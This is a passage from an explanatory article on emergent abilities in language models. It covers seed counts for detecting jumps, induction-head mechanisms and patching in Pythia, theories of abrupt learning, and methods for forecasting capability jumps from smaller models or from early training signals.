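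If the odds of success change gradually with model size, some sizes will produce both successes and failures when retrained from different seeds, whereas under a strict threshold all models below a certain size fail and all models above it succeed. The most informative experiment is therefore to retrain the sizes on either side of the jump, and any between them, and look for one that produces both outcomes.

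How many runs this takes depends on the success rate at that size:

| True success rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing both outcomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 20% or 80% | 14 |
| 10% or 90% | 29 |
| 5% or 95% | 59 |

Six runs that all fail are decent evidence against a 50% success rate, but not against a 10% one. If no run succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 1.5% after 200. Claims about a minimum capacity therefore need hundreds of runs, and three runs support little more than a warning.

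Comparing two sizes requires at least four runs of each. If three small models fail and three large ones succeed, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, and with four of each it gives 0.03. If ten small models fail and ten large ones succeed, the success rate has probably risen from below 26% to above 74%. That increase could still be gradual if the two sizes are far apart, and researchers can find out only by testing models of intermediate size. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 20% from one of 50%, researchers need about 39 runs at each size.

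A few runs can reveal two clusters without showing how often runs fail. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) makes this point about its own experiments, which trained a 1.5B model to imitate a stronger one and used three to six seeds per setting. If two of six runs fail, for example, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

Researchers should plot every run as a separate point. If half the runs score 0% and half score 95%, reporting an average of 48% with an error bar hides the fact that no run scored near 48%. Researchers should also fix the number of runs and the definition of success before seeing any scores, because moving the cutoff can change the success rate. Clusters of high and low scores are easier to trust if they also appear in a continuous metric.

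For Pythia, checking jumps at sizes up to 410M parameters only requires running the test on the fifty released models. No such set exists for the 1B model, and training ten copies of it would take about 1.5 × 10²² operations, nearly as much as training the 12B model once. Testing several checkpoints from a single run takes less compute, but it doesn't replace new seeds, because every checkpoint shares the same initial weights and early training.

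## What changes inside the model when an ability appears

Retraining a model from several seeds shows how often it learns a task, but not how the models that learn it differ internally from those that don't. To find out, researchers compare a model's components just before and just after it learns the task. Copying is the ability they understand best, and it is one of the tasks on which Pythia's accuracy jumps.

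### Copying in two steps

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 100% among that token and the ones before it. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and they set how much each position contributes. Other weights in the head determine what information it takes from those positions. The head then adds the weighted mix to the token's vector.

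Suppose the prompt is "K 7 M 2 K", which suggests that 7 comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers produce this answer:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector for 7 now records that K came before it, and the vector for 2 records that M did.
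2. An induction head in a later layer, working from the final K, puts most of its weight on positions that record a preceding K. That leads it to 7, and it raises the probability of 7 as the next token.

The mechanism works on random tokens because K and 7 don't need to have appeared together in the training text. It needs two layers because a head compares only the vectors at two positions, and the vector for 7 contains no information about K until an earlier layer adds it. Pythia 70M has six layers, so a lack of layers doesn't explain why it fails at copying.

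Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the gap between the models' loss at the 50th token of a text and their lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there.

To test whether induction heads caused this improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models then learned to use their context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all the benefit of context. For models with billions of parameters, the evidence is mostly correlational. Some induction heads in a 13B model also matched words with similar meanings, for example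 when translating, but a few examples don't show that such heads account for most in-context learning at that size.

### When each Pythia run learns to copy

Baherwani and colleagues looked for when the change happens in the fifty Pythia runs, ten at each of the five sizes from 14M to 410M. Their main prompt gives a string of numbers and then repeats all but the last one, which the model must supply. They count the ability as having emerged in a run if the correct token is the most probable next token at the final checkpoint.

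The point of emergence is the first checkpoint at which the correct token ranks first. The researchers found it by binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle of training and then repeatedly halving the range that contained the change. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model keeps the ability once it appears, which they checked. Their estimate is the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so for most of training it can be wrong by up to 500 steps.

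All ten runs at 160M and 410M eventually solved the repetition prompt, unlike the smaller ones. Larger models also reached emergence earlier on average, though the timing varied between runs of the same size. The trends were similar on three other prompts. One required completing a word that had appeared earlier, and even small models learned this early in training. Another required continuing a numbered list. The third required continuing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which many of the smaller runs never learned.

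The correct token's probability rises sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Because probability is continuous, Baherwani and colleagues treat this rise as evidence against the view that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. It is evidence of fast learning, but checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so the rise may be less sudden than it looks.

### Patching later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

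A change in attention at the same time as a change in ability could be a coincidence. Baherwani and colleagues therefore tested whether the new attention patterns were enough to produce the ability:

1. They took the first checkpoint that solved the prompt and the checkpoint just before it.
2. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and saved the attention pattern of every head.
3. They ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replaced one head's pattern with the saved one. All the weights stayed as they were in the earlier checkpoint, including those that determine what the head passes on.
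4. They recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head.
5. They left out heads that had merely shifted weight to the first token, a common habit of attention heads that seems unrelated to the task. Then they replaced the patterns of the 16 most helpful heads together.

This recovered most of the difference in probability between the two checkpoints. Using fewer heads recovered less. On the repetition prompt, the helpful heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention almost evenly one checkpoint earlier.

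The earlier checkpoint could therefore do most of the task once its heads attended to the right positions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the test probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers chose the 16 heads that helped on a particular prompt and then measured the benefit on that same prompt. Choosing the heads on some prompts and patching them on others would be a stricter test.

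They checked whether different copying prompts rely on the same heads. In Pythia 410M, the lists of 16 heads for two prompts shared about six on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The comparison covers only the seven runs that solved every copying prompt. The other three must have failed at least one, so the claim that all ten runs succeed at 410M holds for the repetition prompt but not for copying in general.

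Finding different heads or circuits in a small and a large model is weak evidence that the large one works in a new way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying from Pythia models with 70M to 1.4B parameters. Each circuit was a small set of connections meant to be enough for the task. The circuits varied with how common the prompt's tokens were, and even between repeated extractions, but circuits found with one kind of token also worked with the others.

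The heads involved can also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked Pythia 1B and two other models of about that size. Most of the final induction heads were identifiable within the first 2% of training, but many other early induction heads later stopped copying, and new ones replaced them. Only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both.

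A sudden change in an attention pattern can have a gradual cause. An attention head computes a score for each position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. With 100 positions and equal scores, the right position gets 1% of the weight. Raising its score in three equal steps of 2.3 increases its weight to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. Patching shows that the patterns matter, but finding out whether the scores also jumped would require plotting them.

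The study's scope is narrow as well. It tests single prompts and elementary tasks, and no model is larger than 410M.

### Why the right pattern takes so long to learn

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks that have one. In the first task, the model sees a row of random bits and has to produce a second row. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of bits in a fixed subset of the first row are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model must learn which bits belong to each subset.

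The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps. The researchers traced one of these drops to two heads that had jointly learned which bits determined one of the outputs. Difficulty depended on both the length of the row and the size of the subset:

- With 8 bits, the model learned the task for every subset size.
- With 16 bits, it struggled most when each output depended on about half of the inputs.
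- With 32 bits, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one input or on all of them.

With 16 bits and subsets of eight, the model had barely begun to learn the task after 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions let it learn the task in under 1,000. Finding those positions was the hard part, and the rest was easy to learn once the bonus identified them.

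In the second task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row, according to a rule the model must infer. The correct pattern is simple, but longer rows still delayed learning. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the bonus, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. When the total width was fixed, many small heads worked better than a few large ones, although very small heads slowed learning on the second task. Extra layers made the first task harder, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed it. Adding parameters can therefore help or hurt, depending on which part of the model they enlarge.

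Comparing two Pythia models gives a rough check on whether head count matters. The 410M model has 384 attention heads and the 1B model has only 128, yet the 1B model copies about as accurately and scores higher on the harder copying task (56% against 45%). Head count may still affect how early a model learns to copy, but it doesn't explain these final scores.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain mathematically why such learning starts slowly and then speeds up. In their simplified model, only one of T tokens matters, and each token is a vector of d numbers. Let a be the advantage in attention score that the relevant token has over the others, and let w measure how well the model has learned to turn that token into the answer. Near the start of training,

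growth rate of w = (1 + a) / (T × √d)

growth rate of a = w / (T × √d)

Both quantities start at zero. Attention can't improve until w has grown a little, because attending to the right token doesn't help while the model can't use it. After that, each quantity speeds up the growth of the other. In simulations, the plateau's length was roughly proportional to T × √d and fell in proportion to how often the relevant token appeared in the sequence.

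Copying takes longer to learn because it requires two attention patterns. Zucchet and colleagues trained small transformers to recall which token had been paired with a given one, a task that an induction head can solve. The plateau grew with the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it almost five times as long. They suspect the exponent is so high because two layers have to learn their patterns together. The second head can't work without the first, which is of little use for copying on its own.

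### How abrupt skills can add up to a smooth loss

If models learn skills this abruptly, it may seem odd that their average loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain this with the idea behind the loss thresholds discussed earlier, that a model learns separate skills all at once, starting with the most frequently useful. They assume that the frequencies follow a power law. If skill k is useful with probability

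pₖ ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

then after a model has learned the first n skills,

loss − lowest possible loss ∝ n^(−α)

Here α is a positive constant. The sum is easy to do for α = 1. The first skill is then useful on 61% of tokens, the second on 15%, the third on 7% and the tenth on 0.6%. Suppose that each token needs one skill and costs a loss of 1 if the model lacks it, and 0 otherwise:

| Skills learned | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
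|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.135 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| Score on a test of the tenth skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Each doubling of the number of skills roughly halves the loss, with no visible step where the model learns the tenth.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills grows in proportion to model size, and loss follows a power law in size with exponent α. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083, leaving out the largest model they tested because it didn't fit the curve. They also derived a power law for training time, with exponent α / (α + 1), by assuming that rarer skills take proportionally more steps to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes this exponent as usually too low.

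To show that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, while average loss fell smoothly as network size and training time increased.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens across Pythia sizes and found some that improved at a single size, but most improved at several. This fits their model if most tokens depend on many skills, but it also fits an account in which nothing is abrupt. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation, and that an apparently sharp drop on one token could be noise because they had only one run per size.

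### The percolation account

The quantization model treats skills as independent, so it doesn't explain why several tasks might improve together. The definition of emergence in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) requires sudden improvement on a task, simultaneous improvement on other tasks, and evidence that the model has just learned a structure in the data on which those tasks depend. Pythia's scores on copying and on the Word Index task both rise sharply between 70M and 410M parameters, which fits the second condition.

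A small transformer trained on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly began to choose verbs that suited their subjects and objects, which it had almost never done before. Soon afterwards, it abruptly got better at unscrambling sentences and at writing sentences with given words.

The model learned much later which descriptions suit which entities. Lubana and colleagues explain the delay with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters in a network join up. Suppose the training text includes "the man walks", "the lawyer walks" and "the man is tall". Since men and lawyers share a property, a model might infer that a lawyer can be tall, even if that isn't in the text. On a graph, each sentence is a line between an entity and a property, and the model can make the inference because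 a path connects "lawyer" to "tall".

At first, new lines join only small clusters. If the lines are random, a large cluster begins to form when the number of lines reaches about

√(number of entities × number of properties)

With 100 entities and 400 properties, the threshold is about 200 of the 40,000 possible pairs. With 1,600 properties, it is about 400. Each additional sentence changes little, but beyond the threshold the number of possible inferences grows quickly. The largest cluster grows continuously from almost nothing, so the theory predicts a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump.

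Two results of the experiment fit this account. The model eventually scored 30% to 35% on the descriptions, while memorising the pairs it had seen could explain a score of at most 20%. Adding more descriptive properties delayed the transition but not the learning of verbs. However, the researchers varied the amount of data, not the size of the model, so the theory doesn't explain why a jump would occur between two Pythia models trained on the same text.

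### From training time to model size

A mechanism can show that a model changed abruptly during training. By itself, it doesn't show that ability changes abruptly with model size, because a plot against size compares different models at the end of their training. Zucchet and colleagues note that it is still unclear how the two kinds of emergence are related.

One can produce the other if larger models learn earlier and every model trains for the same number of steps. All Pythia models stop after 143,000 steps. In the invented example below, each doubling of size halves the typical time it takes to learn a skill:

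| Parameters | 50M | 100M | 200M | 400M | 800M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical steps needed | 400,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Typical run after 143,000 steps | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Share of runs that succeed | 7% | 31% | 70% | 94% | 99% |

Learning time changes smoothly with model size, but the typical score jumps between 100M and 200M parameters. The jump would fall between 400M and 800M if training stopped at 30,000 steps, and between 50M and 100M if it stopped at 300,000. The last row assumes that about two-thirds of runs take between half and twice the typical time. Individual runs still either fail or succeed, so this variation would also produce the clusters of runs that Zhao and colleagues found.

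Baherwani and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their larger models learned to repeat earlier and more reliably. Two other studies complicate it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked how Pythia models from 70M to 12B parameters learned four simple tasks. At most sizes, the abilities and the attention heads behind them appeared after similar numbers of training tokens. Above a certain size, more parameters no longer sped up learning. On the John and Mary task, models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models were about as slow as the 160M model.

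Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads begin to form. In models from 50M to 7B parameters, the timing depended on the batch size B, the number of sequences in each training step, and on the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence:

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

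Pythia uses batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 390 steps for every model size. Pythia 12B's jump in copying comes slightly later, between steps 512 and 1,000. The timing was also stable across three seeds in each of the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues retrained.

If induction heads begin to form at about the same step in every Pythia model, their first appearance can't explain why the 410M model copies almost perfectly and the 70M model hardly ever does. The studies don't necessarily conflict, because Aoyama and colleagues record when a head starts to attend to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues record when the right answer outranks every other token. The heads in a small model may form at about the same step as those in a large one but take much longer to become strong enough to rank the right answer first, or never become strong enough.

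A small model may fail at copying because its training stopped too early or because it is too small to learn the task. More training would help only in the first case. Researchers can partly test these explanations without new training by using the existing Pythia checkpoints to plot copying accuracy against model size at steps 3,000, 30,000 and 143,000. If the jump moves to smaller models as training continues, the fixed stopping point at least partly determines where it appears. If the jump stays between the same two sizes, limited capacity becomes more likely, though a small model might still learn after step 143,000.

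The smallest models can get worse during training. van der Wal and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy fell between about steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size they tested except 410M, and fell most in the smallest models. They link this to a known problem in which a small model's vectors have too few dimensions for its large vocabulary. If copying declines in the same way, comparing only the final checkpoints would exaggerate the jump, so the plot should also show each model's best score during training.

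## Predicting a jump from smaller models

Most of the checks so far test whether a jump is as sharp as it looks. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an emergent ability must also be one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. The only way to test this is to make a prediction without using the larger models' scores.

Predicting the jump in Pythia's copying scores is harder than fitting a curve afterwards. An S-shaped curve can pass close to the scores of all ten model sizes, but a forecast made from only the 14M, 31M and 70M models misses the jump. These models score 3.0%, 1.6% and 4.8%. Converting their scores into average margins and fitting a straight line against the logarithm of model size gives a forecast of 5% at 160M and 6% at 410M, compared with actual scores of 52% and 99%.

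A forecaster should decide what counts as success before seeing the result. The permitted error should be small compared with the jump, since an error of 5 points is good if accuracy rises by 50 but useless if it rises by 6. The forecast should also be more accurate than assuming that the larger model will score the same as the best small one. For Pythia 160M, the straight-line forecast is no better than this assumption. The difference in model size matters too, since predicting the performance of a model slightly larger than the rest, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil, is much easier than predicting that of a model 100 times larger.

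*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between forecasts made before and after a jump has begun. Once models are above chance and improving smoothly, researchers can often predict the scores of much larger ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 using models trained with a thousandth of the compute. When every available model is still at chance, researchers have far less evidence for a forecast, and only this case tests whether an ability was unpredictable in the sense used in the definition of emergence.

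### From compute to loss to accuracy

Meta wanted to know how well its 405B model would do on benchmarks before training it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a forecast for ARC Challenge in two steps:

1. Meta trained models with 40M to 16B parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations, and found the best model size for each amount of compute. It fitted a line relating compute to these models' loss on the correct answers, and extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.
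2. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, and used the curve to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score.

This approach is useful because loss on the correct answers can improve while accuracy is still at chance. The forecast covers a 3,800-fold increase in compute. Meta reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score, but doesn't give the size of the error.

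The second step is less impressive as a forecast. Researchers can't learn from small models what accuracy goes with a loss that none of them has reached, so Meta added the Llama 2 models, the largest of which took 84 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that ARC accuracy in the lettered format jumps between 10²² and 10²³ operations, just above the range of Meta's small runs. If Meta used that format, the Llama 2 models supplied the part of the curve that a forecaster would have had to predict. The result is good evidence that researchers can extrapolate loss on the correct answers a long way, but little evidence that they could have predicted the jump from small models alone.

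In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a better early signal than answer loss. They run an expert's worked solution through the model and record how well the model's predictions match it at each token, for example whether the expert's token is among the model's five most probable. A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps after reading the ones before them. These measures roughly halved the error of other methods when used to forecast later checkpoints of a training run from early ones, over an 18-fold range of compute. The forecasts follow a single run, so they don't test whether these measures would reveal a jump between model sizes.

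### Using fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Fine-tuning on a task moves the jump to weaker models, and Snell and colleagues use this shift to forecast where the jump will occur without fine-tuning. Like Du and colleagues, they measure scale by pretraining loss, L, and describe accuracy as flat down to a threshold, E, and rising in a straight line beyond it:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

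Here B is the score before the rise and A is the slope. After fine-tuning on D examples, the threshold is

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take checkpoints with different losses from a model that can't yet do the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different numbers of examples, and test them.
3. Fit both formulas to all the results together.
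4. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. E(D) is then the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

As an invented example, let k be 0.08, α be 1 and C be 1.6, with natural logarithms. Accuracy then starts to rise at a loss of 2.32 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 2.21 after 2,000 and 2.10 after 500. A small model whose final loss is 1.9 passes all three thresholds, so researchers can measure them. With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the formula gives a threshold of 1.73, which this model never reaches.

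Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, with 3B, 7B and 13B parameters. They used four tasks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3B model, which had barely begun to improve on any of the tasks, and used the larger models to find the true thresholds. The forecasts for all four tasks were within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their criterion for success.

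They then left out the later 3B checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model past the jump on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. In the Pythia family, a fourfold increase in compute corresponds to about two steps in model size. Forecasts from even weaker checkpoints failed, some badly. The GSM8K figure slightly overstates how early the method works, because it is based on the earliest successful forecast, even though a forecast that used more compute narrowly missed.

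An error of 0.1 in predicted loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues give an example in their forecast for LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 7B and 13B models solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70B model solved 0.16%. The researchers predicted that accuracy would start to rise at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70B model, which they converted to roughly 325B parameters, with a 90% interval from 250B to 500B. At that scale, reducing loss by 0.15 takes more than four times as many parameters.

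Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size. Llama 3 405B is not a substitute, because Meta trained it on different text and far more of it.

The four successful forecasts are the best direct evidence that researchers can predict some jumps from models that haven't made them. But Snell and colleagues already knew the outcomes, and they compared different versions of the formula on the same tasks. All four tasks also had a jump, so the experiment can't show how often the method would predict a jump that never happens. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold, or whether it teaches the ability or brings out one the model already has, but this matters less for forecasting than whether the threshold moves in a regular way.

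### Pooling models from many families

A single model family often has too few sizes for a reliable forecast. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used compute to forecast performance within the Qwen1.5 and OPT families. In each family, the forecast was accurate on one task and wrong on another.

Their main method pools 77 base models from 21 families, including the eight Pythia sizes from 70M to 12B and the four original LLaMA models. Compute is a poor common scale for such a mixture, because some families get much more ability from the same compute than others. Ruan and colleagues replaced it with the models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, HellaSwag and the programming test HumanEval. They condensed these scores with principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums that capture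 most of the differences between models. Three sums, S₁ to S₃, captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. The forecast for a new task is

accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and the βs and α are fitted constants.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the constants to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, and tested the formula on the other 30. They used four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because too many models below the original limit were already nearly perfect. The formula's forecasts had much smaller errors than forecasts from training compute, and forecasts from parameter count had the largest errors.

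They also published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the four tasks held up well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing models, since nobody could have adjusted the formulas to match the new scores.

The published formulas can be rewritten in terms of the compute that a Llama 2 model would need for the same ability. They then imply these accuracies:

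| Task | 10²² operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 1.6% | 11% | 47% |
| Questions in Persian | 0.2% | 2.2% | 19% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 3.2% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Accuracy on subtraction rises from 3% to 89% with a tenfold increase in compute. Most people would call that a jump, but the formula that predicts it came from weaker models, so a steep rise can be predictable.

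However, the formula predicts a large model's subtraction score from that model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which aren't available until the model has been trained. The tests show that an ability is in line with the model's other abilities, which helps in judging whether a surprising score is unusual. A developer who wants a forecast before training must first predict the benchmark scores from compute. Within most families, S₁ rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but errors in predicting the benchmark scores would carry over into the forecast.

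Some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, so this doesn't test only forecasting from models that fail. On the Persian questions, where few of them did, the forecast was less certain. The method did less well on transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, Wei's main example of a jump that remains when the metric changes. It predicted that scores would rise, but the actual results followed a different course. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks don't cover the skills this task needs.

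### How often the trends hold

Successful forecasts on a few tasks don't show how common predictable tasks are. Lourie and colleagues classified 18 of 46 tasks (39%) as predictable, meaning that scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put tasks that followed an S-shaped curve in a separate "breakthrough" group, although Ruan and colleagues forecast tasks with such curves. On the other hand, Lourie and colleagues classified the trends after seeing all the models' scores. The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with a simple trend, not the share of forecasts that would have succeeded.

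The same trend can also look different to different researchers. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training corpora seemed better. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range, but another group's models, which covered a wider range, did show one. Flat scores from models with similar losses are therefore poor evidence that a task is unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues recommend that researchers check that a trend holds for their own models and tests before relying on it.

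Even the loss of small models can be misleading. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by researchers at Meta and New York University, reports that scaling laws for loss hold for models as small as 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for good training settings, such as the learning rate. The researchers fitted laws to models with 4M to 34M parameters and checked them on models of up to 268M. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they found no law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

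Small models need this search because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings brought the 4M model within 0.1 bits per character of its best possible loss, compared with 28.1% for the 134M model. If a developer trains each size once, the smallest models are likely to fall further short of their best performance than the largest, which could make a jump in a plot of accuracy against model size look steeper than it would with well-tuned models.

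A good scaling law can still predict poorly far from the data. When the researchers fitted the same law to separate sets of 128 runs at each size, the fits agreed closely near the measured sizes but diverged farther away, largely because they gave very different values for the loss that remains at infinite scale.

*Small-Scale Experiments* recommends using small models to compare designs, assuming that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities. Under this assumption, a researcher can choose the better of two architectures without knowing which abilities it will have at a larger size.

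### Forecasting when a model will learn to copy

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) uses an internal signal to predict the training step at which a model will learn to copy. Copying relies on induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head, so Howe treats the appearance of a previous-token head as a sign that copying will soon follow.

The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed. They learned an artificial language in which some passages repeated, and copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs that formed a previous-token head earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The head gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training. A high correlation alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because an alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps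 of warning, when the change was already under way.

Howe used half the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and copying began within that interval in all 15 remaining runs. For comparison, always guessing the middle of the observed range could be wrong by 875 steps. Howe then publicly registered the rule before training new models. Its predictions were correct for all ten runs of a wider model trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

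Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not learn to copy, some on text without repetition and others with only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful even without copying. There, the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the model could not learn to copy. Adding a requirement for early improvement on repeated text removed the false alarms, and the stricter rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs where the model did learn to copy.

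The fixed gap of 975 steps was also unreliable, because halving either the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. A ratio worked better. Copying appeared at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 would mean copying at about step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate.

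All these forecasts predict when an ability will appear during a training run. Howe acknowledges that they don't predict the model size at which it appears. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined, from models with 70M to 410M parameters, copying always appeared after about 2.1 billion tokens, so its timing doesn't indicate which sizes will copy well at the end of training. The method also needs a known internal precursor, which most abilities of concern to safety researchers lack.

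In the Pythia checkpoints, the 70M model formed a strong induction head at about the same time as the larger models, but by 67 billion tokens its highest induction score had fallen from 0.93 to 0.36. Its final copying accuracy of 5% may therefore be low partly because it lost an ability it had gained earlier. If so, the failed forecast at the start of this section used misleading scores. Running the same copying prompts on the 70M checkpoint from step 1,000 would show whether an earlier score gives a better forecast.

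### What developers and official assessments claim

According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the way models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". CADE's summary of the report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, mentions that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, plateau or accelerate.

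Developers have made more confident claims about particular tests. Meta called its ARC Challenge forecast quite accurate, and OpenAI reported predictions across a thousandfold increase in compute. These claims are compatible with the official assessment because OpenAI's predictions were for abilities that had already begun to improve, and Meta could use Llama 2 to see how accuracy rises as loss falls. For abilities on which every available model is near chance, Snell and colleagues could make predictions only for models trained with up to about two to four times as much compute.

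The evidence therefore supports the claim that jumps are "often difficult to predict", but not the stronger claim that they are unpredictable in principle. If a company's next model uses ten times the compute of its last, a method that can forecast only up to four times the compute could miss a jump when applied only to the old model. Repeating the forecast with checkpoints from the new run would give the company some warning before training ends.

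Even an accurate forecast of a benchmark score may be little help in predicting a model's practical consequences. The official assessment warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Nearly all the forecasts above predict scores on fixed tests, and none predicts the harm a model could do once people use it.
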